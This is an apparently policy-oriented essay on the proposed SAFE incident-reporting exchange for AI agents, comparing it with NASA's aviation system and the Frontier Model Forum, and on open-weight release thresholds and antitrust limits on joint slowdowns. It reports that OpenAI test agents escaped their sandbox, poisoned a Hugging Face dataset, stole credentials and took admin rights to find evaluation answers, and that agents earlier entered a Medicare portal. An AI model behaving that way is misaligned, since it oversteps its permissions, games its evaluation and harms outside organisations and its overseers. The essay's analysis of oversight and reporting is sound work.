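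The three events all concern security. A chatbot that explains how to grow a pathogen would not fall under any of them, although many people would call that the worse failure. Some costly mistakes by agents may not count either. If the insurer's agent in the previous section obeyed the hidden instruction and paid the claimant $50,000, it would not have entered anyone else's system or leaked anything confidential. In *SAFE Explained*, Brandon James Allen of the security company Mitiga argues that the scope should go beyond harm to third parties, because most AI activity happens inside a company's own systems. He adds that the incident is sometimes the AI's failure to act.

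After a reportable event, the member would have to preserve the prompts, the agent's step-by-step trace, its tool calls, and the identities, permissions and credentials it used. According to the newsletter of the technology company TinyFish, the draft covers nine categories of evidence, including records of when a person approved an action. Justin Boitano, an NVIDIA vice president, compared the harness to an aircraft's flight recorder because it can monitor everything the agent does.

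Many companies probably couldn't supply all this today. Mitiga's co-founder Ariel Parnes suggests that security managers imagine an agent went rogue yesterday and ask how much of the evidence they could produce. Mitiga sells products that collect such evidence, but the exercise is useful and free. TinyFish notes that a list of required evidence also affects which incidents anyone recognises. If a company keeps no traces, its agent can probe a supplier's server without leaving anything to report. SAFE would therefore work better if members had to keep basic logs all the time, not only once something goes wrong.

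The deadlines come in stages.

| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tells the affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Tells customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Sends SAFE an initial confidential report |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, when appropriate |
| 90 days | Gives an update on repairs |

Cybersecurity Dive reports that the public report is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", which leaves a reluctant member plenty of room.

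SAFE would then compare reports to find controls that fail repeatedly. For example, if three members reported that agents had found working passwords in shared folders, SAFE could publish a detection rule for exposed passwords and a test that any company could run on its own agents. The Linux Foundation envisages detection rules and tests like these, along with model configurations and policies that software can apply automatically.

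None of this was in operation when the draft appeared, and no launch date had been set. The Open Secure AI Alliance still listed SAFE as a current request for comments in September.

### The deadlines in the Hugging Face case

The attack on Hugging Face is the obvious case for testing these deadlines, although neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belongs to the alliance and the draft was not binding. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI resumed its evaluations on 7 July. The models under test included an internal research model trained to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. The models escaped the test environment through a flaw in the software that supplied its packages. The Record reports that they then identified Hugging Face as a likely source of answers to the evaluation.

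The intrusion began on Saturday 11 July. The agents poisoned a dataset so that one of Hugging Face's machines would run their code, then stole cloud credentials. They gained administrator rights over several of the company's clusters in under 13 hours, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

Hugging Face published its disclosure on Thursday 16 July without knowing whose agents had attacked it. It had found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, and was still checking whether customers' data was affected. OpenAI, apparently unaware of its own part in the breach, contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether it was affected.

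On 19 July OpenAI identified an attack on its package store, linked it to agents in its cybersecurity tests and began revoking credentials. Some of those credentials belonged to Hugging Face, so OpenAI asked the company on 20 July to help revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, and OpenAI realised that the two companies had been investigating the same incident. OpenAI made its role public the next day.

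Neither Axios nor Cybersecurity Dive specifies which event starts the reporting periods. If they start on 20 July, when OpenAI identified its agents as the likely source, the confidential report is due on 24 July, the public report on 19 August and the update on repairs on 18 October. The table shows how much the due dates depend on the starting event.

| Clock starts | Report to SAFE | Public report | Update on repairs |
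|---|---|---|---|
| 11 July: the intrusion begins | 16 July | 10 August | 9 October |
| 16 July: Hugging Face discloses it | 22 July | 15 August | 14 October |
| 19 July: OpenAI finds the attack on its own systems | 23 July | 18 August | 17 October |
| 20 July: OpenAI connects the two | 24 July | 19 August | 18 October |

If the reporting deadline ran from the intrusion, OpenAI would have had to report on 16 July, four days before it knew there was anything to report. Counting from the company's discovery is fairer, but it rewards companies for not looking. The American securities regulator has a similar four-day rule for cyberattacks on listed companies, and it counts only from when the company decides that the incident is material, which gives the company some reason to decide slowly. SAFE could reduce the problem by counting from reasonable suspicion, which for OpenAI would have been 19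 July at the latest.

OpenAI was slow to publish a fuller account. On 29 July, Forlini was still contrasting Hugging Face's detailed report with seven bullet points from OpenAI. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, alongside reports from two independent research firms (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). That was 37 days after OpenAI had made the connection, a week past the draft's 30-day deadline. However, the draft asks only for a preliminary factual report by then, and OpenAI could argue that its July statements were enough. The drafters could prevent this argument by listing the facts the preliminary report must contain, such as which systems the agent entered and how long it spent there.

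The case also shows that a company may not know at first whom to notify. OpenAI found that the agents had also used other organisations' publicly exposed credentials in the attack. Each of these organisations needed to change its credentials, but would not have learned this from a notice sent only to Hugging Face.

SAFE would probably not have helped the two companies find each other much sooner. For a few days, Hugging Face had evidence of an attack by unknown agents while OpenAI had evidence of agents misbehaving in its tests. An exchange that received both accounts could have matched them. But members have four business days to report, so Hugging Face could have detected the intrusion on Monday 13 July and reported it on time on Friday 17 July. OpenAI's report wasn't due until the following week. To catch an attack in progress, members would need a way to send a few technical details within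 hours, such as the addresses and credentials the agents used, and explain the incident later.

### An intrusion that went unnoticed for weeks

None of the deadlines would shorten the time a developer takes to discover an incident. In an earlier case, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI discovered the access in August and told the government on 10 September.

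The government therefore waited 84 days. Most of that time, between six and eleven weeks, passed before OpenAI knew what had happened. OpenAI then took at least ten days to tell the government, even if it discovered the access on the last day of August. Under the SAFE draft, the exchange would have received a confidential report by 4 September at the latest. The draft also requires members to tell affected organisations as soon as possible.

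In the Hugging Face attack, the victim noticed the intrusion within days and announced it. In the Medicare portal case, OpenAI's own review found the incident first, so the government depended on the company to find it and report it. A reporting rule can shorten only the delay between discovering an incident and reporting it. SAFE should at least ask when the event happened, when it was discovered and when the victim was told. A member that regularly takes two months to notice what its agents have done has poor monitoring, even if it then meets every reporting deadline.

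### What pilots get for reporting

SAFE is modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since the 1970s. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have submitted roughly 2 million reports to it, according to Mitiga.

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes a near miss of his own. He was flying near a busy airport when another radio call blocked part of a controller's instruction. The controller had told him to stay out of the controlled airspace, but he thought he had permission to enter and flew through a corner of it. Nothing happened, but the same misunderstanding could cause a collision on another day, so he filed a report.

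He was willing to do so partly because the report went to NASA, which can't punish pilots, and not to the Federal Aviation Administration, the regulator that can. NASA also protects the identity of people who report, and TinyFish states that NASA has never exposed one. A pilot who files promptly gets limited immunity from penalties for an unintentional violation, but this doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA keeps individual reports confidential, but any pilot can search its anonymised database or read the bulletins it compiles from the reports.

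SAFE copies the confidentiality and the emphasis on learning. It has no equivalent of the immunity, and the Linux Foundation promises a neutral operator without yet having one. (Who would control the exchange is a matter for the alliance's rules.)

Boitano's comparison with flight recorders also mixes two institutions. Recorders mainly serve accident investigators, who have legal powers to obtain evidence after a crash. NASA's system depends on people choosing to report mistakes that nobody else may have noticed. SAFE covers both break-ins and near misses, but its staff could not compel a member to hand over a trace, and they cannot offer immunity to a member who volunteers one.

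### Why members may stay silent

TinyFish quotes the draft as stating that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". That is fair to victims, who never agreed to give up their rights. But in court, a victim's lawyer can demand the traces that a member preserves for SAFE.

To illustrate the effect on near misses with invented figures, suppose a company's agent tries a stolen password on a supplier's server, but the password fails and the supplier doesn't notice. The company's lawyers estimate that the company would lose $5 million if the details reached a court, or $10 million if it also appeared to have hidden them.

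| Event | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss that nobody outside has noticed | 3% chance of losing $5 million: $150,000 | 0.2% chance of losing $10 million: $20,000 |
| Break-in that the victim is investigating | Certain loss of $5 million | 80% chance of losing $10 million: $8 million |

Krell expects the highest value to come from reports of near misses, because an agent that probes a boundary and fails "never gets published". Victims often make break-ins public anyway, as Hugging Face did. A company that considers only its own interests reports the break-in but not the near miss, so the lack of legal protection does the most damage to near-miss reporting, where the exchange could add the most.

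SAFE's supporters expect members to report anyway. According to Axios, they are relying on the habits of cybersecurity staff, who already share information about threats. Julien Soriano, a vice president at NVIDIA, told Axios there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. Parnes adds that engineers rather than lawyers will shape the discussions. He thinks SAFE can work only as a scheme for learning, because disclosure rules like the securities regulator's four-day deadline lead companies to share the minimum.

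These habits are real, but most threat intelligence describes what an outside attacker did. A bank that shares a criminal's internet address admits nothing about itself, whereas a SAFE report describes how the member's own agent went wrong. Soriano was also speaking at a conference where the draft had just appeared, before any member had an embarrassing incident to report. SAFE has also borrowed the four-day period that Parnes gives as an example of the wrong approach. Because that deadline looks like a legal one, lawyers will probably read reports before they go out.

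One encouraging sign in the Hugging Face case is that the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said publicly that he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. A victim in the same industry may well prefer help to a lawsuit, but a hospital whose patients' records had leaked would be under much more pressure to sue.

A coalition can't grant immunity from the law. It could remove names before its analysts see a report, have an outside custodian hold the evidence, and get members to promise not to use each other's reports in court. Only legislators could offer more protection, and Justin Philip Flores, a reader of Accascina's article, replied that such an offer would be hard to win support for after a summer in which agents had escaped. He added that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft without a report, while outsiders know nothing about an agent until its operator reports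 on it. Accascina agreed, but answered that SAFE would at least provide a common record where none exists.

The aviation model suggests a rule that legislators might find easier to accept, which would protect prompt reports of unintentional near misses but leave companies fully liable for actual harm. Victims would lose nothing, because near misses harm no one, and the protection would cover the cases where companies now have the strongest reason to stay silent.

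### A narrower exchange among closed-model developers

In March 2025, more than a year before the SAFE draft, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to exchange safety information. The first participants were Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* describes three kinds of information the agreement covers. Members can share vulnerabilities, such as a new way around a model's refusals, and threats, such as signs that a particular group is trying to steal a model. They can also share evidence of dangerous capabilities, including those related to biological weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous action by models.

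The agreement also allows recipients to use the information only for purposes related to safety and security. A company that learns of a new attack can use it to improve its filters, test its models or create training data to fix the weakness. This gives a company that reveals a weakness some assurance that its rivals won't use the knowledge to improve their products in other ways.

The Forum distinguishes this kind of sharing from incident reporting, which it defines as a formal, usually compulsory notice that a company sends to an authority after a specified event. By that definition, SAFE is a hybrid. It has the triggers and deadlines of incident reporting, but members would send their reports to a private exchange so they could learn from one another.

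The Forum warns that companies will limit what they share if taking part exposes them to regulators, and that voluntary channels generally suit near misses better than formal ones. SAFE could follow this advice by keeping its deadlines for actual break-ins and accepting near misses at any time, in a shorter form and without a public report. The Forum also objects to deadlines that assume a company has already found the cause. SAFE does better here because its first report is only preliminary and members have up to 90 days to explain their repairs.

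With broad definitions, however, SAFE's 120 members could soon file more reports than anyone could read. If one in 100,000 of Uber's roughly 200,000 daily agent sessions counted as a near miss, Uber alone would file about 730 reports a year. The Forum makes the general point that an organization able to receive reports may not be able to act on them, so SAFE's drafters will have to fund analysts as well as design a form.

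The Forum calls its first year promising and reports that shared information led to concrete improvements at member companies. It gives no figures, so outsiders cannot verify this. It also does not describe what members shared before OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face.

The table sets the three schemes side by side.

| | NASA's aviation system | SAFE draft | Frontier Model Forum agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
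| Who contributes | Pilots, controllers and others in aviation | Developers, deployers, cloud and tool providers, researchers | Member companies that develop advanced models |
| What it handles | Near misses and unintentional violations | Break-ins and leaks by AI systems, and some near misses | Vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities |
| Protection for contributors | Anonymity and limited immunity | Confidentiality | Confidential exchange and limits on use |
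| What outsiders receive | Anonymised database and bulletins | Preliminary reports, and guidance where appropriate | Some practical resources on misuse |
| Evidence that would show it works | Bulletins that change how people fly | SAFE already has a report when an incident becomes public | Members repair flaws that another member found |

Amazon and Microsoft belong to both the Forum and the alliance, so they could in principle pass warnings between the two. But the Forum's limits on use may prevent them from sharing what they learn there. An agreement between the two bodies would be more reliable, and it would bring in OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents caused the incidents that prompted SAFE.

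### Getting the lessons to people who aren't members

Confidential reports help only the people who see the lessons drawn from them. This is a serious limitation for open-weight models, because many of the people who run them do not belong to any coalition. For example, a small clinic that has downloaded a model needs to know that agents built on it tend to search for passwords, but the developer may not know that the clinic exists.

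Accascina proposes that reports stay confidential and lessons become public by default, with narrow, documented and temporary exceptions. The company whose agent failed could correct errors and point out concrete dangers, but would not decide alone whether publication was safe. This seems right, and it fits the alliance's stated belief in openness better than the draft's looser promise to publish "where appropriate". A short delay makes sense when a lesson would help attackers before defenders could act on it, but not to avoid embarrassment.

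Whether a model is open also affects who can report incidents. When an open-weight model goes wrong on a bank's machines, the bank has the records and the developer may never hear about it. SAFE sensibly includes deployers as well as developers. It should also forward the relevant lessons to the model's developer, who can correct the next version and warn people who still use the old one. Criminals who use a model to attack others won't file reports, so information about deliberate misuse has to come from victims and investigators.

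Research on reporting systems suggests that the drafters should decide what the reports are for before they settle the form. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several uses, including preventing repeated failures, discovering new risks, testing whether safeguards work and helping insurers estimate risk. These uses require different information. An engineer who wants to prevent a repeat needs a detailed trace of one event. An insurer would rather have a few facts about every event, along with the number of agents in use. SAFE's evidence list works well for the engineer but is of very little use to the insurer.

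CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues for combining compulsory, voluntary and public reporting, with an independent organisation to receive the reports. A coalition can set up voluntary reporting by itself, but compulsory reporting needs a law. The coalition could also open a channel for the public and for employees, who may know about an incident that their company has decided not to report.

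### Measuring what nobody reports

The number of reports is a poor measure of success. If SAFE received 20 reports in its first year and 60 in its second, agents might have become more dangerous, or members might have become more honest. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, argues in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that people trust aviation because the government records accidents and knows how safe flying is per mile. Agents would need a similar unit, such as sessions. A company with 6 incidents in 3 million sessions has a rate of 2 per million, while one with 2 incidents in 200,000 sessions has a rate of 10 per million, even though it filed fewer reports.

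SAFE could estimate how many break-ins its members fail to report by comparing its files with incidents that come to light in other ways. Suppose members reported 40 break-ins in a year, and 20 break-ins at the same companies came to light through journalists, victims and public databases. If 8 of those 20 were also in SAFE's files, SAFE would have known about 40% of them. If the same share held for all break-ins, the 40 reports would imply a total of about 100. The true total would probably be higher, since companies are more likely to report an incident that the press is about to find. SAFE could publish the estimate each year without naming anyone.

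This method doesn't work for near misses, because no outside list of them exists. With the members' consent, a neutral host could set up realistic decoy servers and leave the passwords where members' agents might find them. The host could then compare the number of times agents tried to get in with the number of attempts members reported. If agents made 50 attempts and members reported 5, the members either missed the other 45 or chose not to report them. The host could find out which by asking each member for its logs.

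## Deciding when to release a model and how fast to advance

An open-weight developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, even if it later learns from an incident report that the model was too dangerous to publish. It therefore has to judge the danger before publication, with less evidence than it would have afterward, and often while competitors are preparing their own releases.

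### From a feared capability to a decision

Suppose a developer has finished training an open-weight model and wonders whether it would help people carry out serious cyberattacks. A careful decision takes six steps:

1. Define the dangerous capability. "Good at hacking" is too vague to test, but testers can check whether the model takes over a simulated company network without a skilled person's help.
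2. Set a threshold before anyone sees the results, for example success in 20 of 100 attempts.
3. Test the model as a determined user could modify it, with its refusals removed, extra training on the task and the best available harness.
4. Compare the result with what people can already download.
5. Decide. A named person or committee should be responsible, preferably outside the team whose product is waiting.
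6. Record the reasons, including the test results, any objections and the evidence that would have changed the decision.

Testing a model only as released, as Artificial Analysis does for its Safety Index, understates the risk of releasing it, because an attacker can retrain the model first. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained copies of the larger model to be as capable as they could at biology and hacking, and then tested the copies. These scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already rated below its own "High" danger level. In biology they scored at most slightly higher than other open models, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

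Few members of an open coalition have the specialists and computing power to test well whether a model's dangerous abilities can be brought out. A coalition could pay for one team to do this for everybody. The team would have to state its budget with each result, because failing to bring out a dangerous ability with $50,000 is only weak evidence that an attacker with $5 million would fail too.

Even a good test shows only the minimum a model can do, because people will later build better harnesses for it. If the retrained model succeeds in 12 of 100 attempts, it is well under the threshold of 20, but if better harnesses add six successes a year, the same weights will reach 24 in two years. The developer of a closed model can test again every few months and react, while an open-weight developer has to allow for those two years of improvement before release, which in practice means setting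 a lower threshold.

Comparing a new model with existing ones can prevent pointless caution. If people can already download ten models with the same ability, holding back an eleventh protects almost nobody. But the comparison is easy to abuse. Suppose the best open model succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts, and a coalition allows each new release to exceed the best existing one by up to 5. After three releases, the best model could succeed in 25, which is 15 more than at the start, even though every release followed the rule. A coalition therefore also needs a fixed ceiling. It should leave closed models out of the comparison, or at least give them less weight, because their developers can still refuse a request or close an account.

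### When the last chance comes

The developer of a closed model can give a hundred customers access, watch what they do, and then expand to ten thousand. An open-weight developer can do part of this by hosting the model as a service for a few months before publishing the weights. The trial may reveal problems in ordinary use, but it shows little about what people could do with a retrained copy.

In a coalition, a developer's last chance to safely withhold a model may come well before publication, just before it shares the unfinished model with its partners. If eight partners hold the weights and each has a 1% chance of leaking them or having them stolen, the chance of at least one leak or theft is about 8%. The developer should therefore test for dangerous capabilities before sharing the weights.

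Announcing a release date further limits a developer's choice of timing. NVIDIA said on 1 December 2026 that Nemotron 4 Super would come out in early 2027. Tom's Hardware reports that CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Salesforce already describe gains from post-training, which suggests that some partners have been working with an early version. NVIDIA could still delay the model, but doing so would now disappoint customers.

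Governments have little time too. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) describes a June 2026 order in which the US government asks developers for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. A month may be enough to run existing tests, but probably not to retrain a large model in several ways and test each version. NDTV's *The Great AI Rift*, an opinion article, says the White House's framework for such reviews reportedly covers only the most powerful closed systems. That would leave out open models, for which review before release matters most.

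### Who can stop a Nemotron model

The Nemotron Coalition shows how these decisions work, or might work, when several companies build a model together. The table draws mainly on NVIDIA's launch announcement.

| Job | What is public |
|---|---|
| Training | Mistral and NVIDIA develop the base model together, on NVIDIA's DGX Cloud |
| Data and expertise | Black Forest Labs contributes work on images and video, Sarvam on languages, and Thinking Machines Lab on data |
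| Testing for quality | Cursor supplies performance requirements and test data; LangChain promises to evaluate capabilities and build a harness |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | The announcement names nobody |
| Stopping a release | The announcement gives no partner a veto and leaves release and timing to NVIDIA's "sole discretion" |

The words "sole discretion" come from a standard disclaimer about NVIDIA's products, so they are weak evidence of how the partners would settle a disagreement. NVIDIA runs the computers, so in practice it could stop the training. A partner could presumably withdraw its staff and refuse to supply more data, but it could not remove what the model had already learned.

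When the coalition launched, it promised to publish the model's weights, although no one could yet have tested the finished model. Publication is therefore the default, and a partner with doubts would have to argue for an exception. The members' contract is not public. It is also not publicly known whether partners hold unreleased weights, what result would stop a release, or whether Mistral could publish the base model if NVIDIA decided against it.

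The coalition has already contributed to one release, Nemotron 3 Ultra, as Channel Post MEA's *NVIDIA Unveils Nemotron 3 Ultra for AI Agents* reports. The model came out on 4 June 2026, 80 days after the coalition's launch. According to NVIDIA's model documentation (2026), development had begun in December 2025, so the partners joined a project well under way. Nemotron 4 will be a better test of joint decisions. The Indian Express' *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* reports that employees expect the largest version to have at least a trillion parameters, though NVIDIA has not confirmed the size.

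### NVIDIA's own release rules

Since NVIDIA seems to make the final decision, its internal rules matter more than the coalition's. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes the version of these rules that applies from August 2025, seven months before the coalition began. NVIDIA gives each product three model risk (MR) scores from 1 to 5, one each for its intended use, capabilities and autonomy. The highest score determines who has to approve the product.

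| Score | Example of a capability at this level | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| MR1–MR2 | Translation; text generation | Engineers document the test results |
| MR3 | Molecule discovery | Engineers also document the safeguards, with periodic reviews |
| MR4 | A wide variety of distinct capabilities | The head of the business unit approves a detailed assessment |
| MR5 | A wide variety of undefined capabilities | An independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee, approves it |

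The difference between "distinct" and "undefined" capabilities matters because the head of a business unit can approve a general-purpose model whose capabilities are "distinct", and that person may well want the product to ship. Simkin and colleagues do not score any Nemotron model.

They write that NVIDIA is not developing frontier models, which they define as models that exceed the most advanced ones in existence. NVIDIA calls Nemotron 3 Ultra "frontier-scale", but that describes its size, so the two statements don't necessarily conflict. The bigger problem is that the definition can exclude dangerous models. NDTV cites an estimate that the best open models trail the closed frontier by about four months. A model that stayed behind the closed frontier would never count as a frontier model, however dangerous it became.

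For the detailed assessment, NVIDIA scores each hazard from 1 to 64 with a formula:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 to 4, and each of the other terms from 0.5 to 2, with higher values for hazards that are harder to detect or predict. The formula doesn't measure how many people would be hurt. A very unlikely disaster with permanent effects, a rapid onset and no warning scores 1 × (2 + 1) × (2 + 2) = 12. A common nuisance with middling values for everything else scores higher, at 4 × (1 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 16. Simkin and colleagues say NVIDIA will also stress-test frontier models against extreme but plausible scenarios, which should catch some of what the formula misses.

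In their example, three controls reduce a disinformation risk score from 49 to 5: blocking harmful prompts, limiting how fast people can use the model, and invisibly marking its output. (The formula can't produce 49, so the example is presumably just a template.) Someone who downloads the weights can drop the first two controls and may be able to remove the third. Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that there are fewer ways to reduce risk with downloadable models. NVIDIA can lower a model from MR5 to MR4 by using technical controls to restrict it to uses the company has tested, but it can't enforce that restriction on someone else's computer.

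NVIDIA has some sensible safeguards against a bad release. It has separate risk teams with authority to intervene in launch decisions, mechanisms to pause development, and a scanner called Garak that probes models for weaknesses before release. But it has not stated what result would make it keep a model's weights private, and Simkin and colleagues do not describe testing retrained copies. NVIDIA plans to restrict the retraining of frontier models in its own software, but an attacker could retrain them with other software.

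### What companies have promised each other

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and NVIDIA was among a few that joined later. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, with thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. This is the closest open-weight developers have come to accepting a joint release rule, but each company sets its own thresholds.

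The open-weight developers that signed have since taken different approaches. Meta published a framework in February 2025 under which it would keep high-risk models internal and stop work on critical-risk ones. It released Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026, then published the weights of the smaller Muse Glimmer in August and promised to publish Spark's too, according to NDTV. This may be a cautious, staged release or a change in commercial plans. Mistral and Z.ai missed the February 2025 deadline. NVIDIA uses risk scores to determine who approves a model, which only partly fulfills the promise to define intolerable risk.

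Mistral and the Korean company NAVER signed the commitments in Seoul, and NVIDIA joined later. Mistral and NAVER are now helping NVIDIA build Nemotron 4. The commitments include no rule for whose threshold would apply to the joint model if the companies' thresholds differed. The partners could agree to use the strictest one.

Anthropic, which sells only closed models, shows how competition can weaken a promise of this kind. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy so that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The payoff example for delay shows why a company would want that condition. But if every company reasons this way, none will pause in a close race, when pauses would be most useful.

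Later proposals tried to get companies to slow down together. On 28 July 2026, the day after the Open Secure AI Alliance launched, staff from rival laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which does not bind anyone to slow down. Fortune (2026) reports that they asked the government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's, Shengjia Zhao. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

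In September, Amodei went further and called for an intentional slowdown. According to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (The Indian Express), he wanted the US government to let competitors discuss it under a "narrow waiver" from competition law. A few weeks later, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

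The one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed it. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign. Each signatory agreed to have controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and an independent committee of its board. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has since linked its agreements with four outside assessors to the accord.

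NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. The accord also fits open weights badly, because the companies promise to monitor their models during deployment as well as training, and a developer can't monitor copies on other people's machines.

| Agreement or proposal | What it asks companies to do | Who sets the limit |
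|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Publish thresholds and hold back a model that exceeds them | Each company |
| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | Pause only with a significant lead | Anthropic |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Nothing directly; it asks government to prepare tools for a slowdown | Nobody yet |
| Amodei's proposal, September 2026 | Coordinate a slower pace under a legal waiver | Companies, with government permission |
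| White House Accord, September 2026 | Maintain controls, audits and board oversight | The accord sets no limit |

### What competition law allows

Competitors that agree to delay a product may be breaking the law, even if they mean well. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Lawfare explains that courts treat price fixing and dividing markets as automatically illegal. For most other agreements, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harm.

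Anthropic has said that a credible joint pause needs several leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify each other, and must specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Lawfare agrees that these features make a pause more likely to hold, but warns that they also make it look like a detailed agreement among competitors about when to sell. Leaving the terms vague would reduce the legal risk but make the pause nearly useless.

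Companies also can't rely on the argument that competition itself is dangerous. The US Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, when a society of engineers used it to defend its ban on competitive bidding. The society had claimed that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings.

The legal risk is already real. ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on 21 September that the four companies faced a claim that they had coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. The allegation is unproven, but it came within two weeks of Amodei's proposal, and even a weak case costs money to defend.

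Shared tests are much easier to justify, because each company still decides for itself what to sell and when. In a 2014 policy statement, the two American competition agencies said that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* considers this a useful model for reports of threats and vulnerabilities, but notes that it doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development, capabilities or release dates. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) reports the Justice Department's view that exchanging information can by itself break the law, even when companies share only combined figures. A testing group should therefore keep release dates, prices and product plans out of its meetings.

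The two sides of the dispute over an antitrust exemption are partly discussing different things. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's competition division, argues that legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Chris Lehane of OpenAI likewise says his company doesn't need a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. They are probably right about tests and warnings. But Amodei also wants companies to slow down together, and their argument gives much less reason to think that would be legal.

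His critics doubt the motive. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, a smaller AI developer, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules under a waiver. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse. By contrast, the International Center for Law & Economics argues that legal uncertainty does harm that goes unnoticed, because companies quietly narrow or abandon joint projects.

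American guidance on collaboration between competitors is unsettled. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines in December 2024 and, as the Mercatus Center notes, asked for comments on new ones on 23 February 2026. Mondaq reports that the Justice Department is considering updated guidance, and that its existing review process lets companies ask about a specific plan in advance. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still inviting experts to debate whether a joint slowdown needs special protection. A coalition with a definite plan would do better to submit it for review than to wait for new guidance.

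European law makes a similar distinction. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty expressly covers agreements that limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The treaty allows an exception for agreements that promote progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, go no further than necessary and preserve competition.

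The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors have useful rules on technical standards, though they do not deal specifically with AI safety. A standard normally raises no problem if anyone can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and everyone can use the result on fair terms. A published safety test can meet all these conditions. Because members would have to comply with a binding release threshold, they would need to justify it, though it might still be legal.

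If open-weight developers jointly withheld weights for safety reasons but kept selling access to the same models, they would be removing a free product that competes with their paid one. To avoid the suspicion that this was their motive, each member could set and publish its own threshold, while an independent laboratory runs the tests.

### Whether open developers could share a threshold

There are good reasons to support a joint threshold. Companies from several countries, including China, accepted the principle in Seoul. Open weights also make one kind of cheating easy to detect, because anyone can download a published model, retrain it and test whether it exceeds the limit. A closed developer could hide the same breach for much longer. And if the most dangerous models need a trillion parameters, few companies can afford to train one, so only those few would need to sign an agreement.

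The main objection to agreeing on a release threshold is that a breach becomes visible only when it is irreversible. A single developer outside the agreement can also defeat its purpose, and NDTV notes that the open models growing fastest in adoption come from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Because training costs fall, a threshold that five companies have to respect this year may have to be respected by twenty in a few years. In cybersecurity, many members of the Open Secure AI Alliance want the capability that a threshold would restrict.

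These objections are weaker for biology. Most members would lose little business by withholding a model that helps people make pathogens, and defenders gain less from having one. A common biological ceiling seems worth attempting even without every developer, since it would at least keep members from being the first to publish such a model. For cybersecurity, a joint testing rule looks more realistic. No member would publish weights until an independent team had tested a retrained copy and the member had published its reasons for going ahead. Each company would still make the final decision, but the rule could delay a release by some weeks, so members should still seek legal advice.

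The gap between closed and open models could help open-weight developers decide when to release a model and how fast to advance. If open models trail by about four months, a closed model that passes a danger threshold in January gives open-weight developers until roughly May to prepare their tests and warn defenders. They would need the closed developer to publish the result promptly, which is a much smaller request than slowing down.

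## Setting the rules for members

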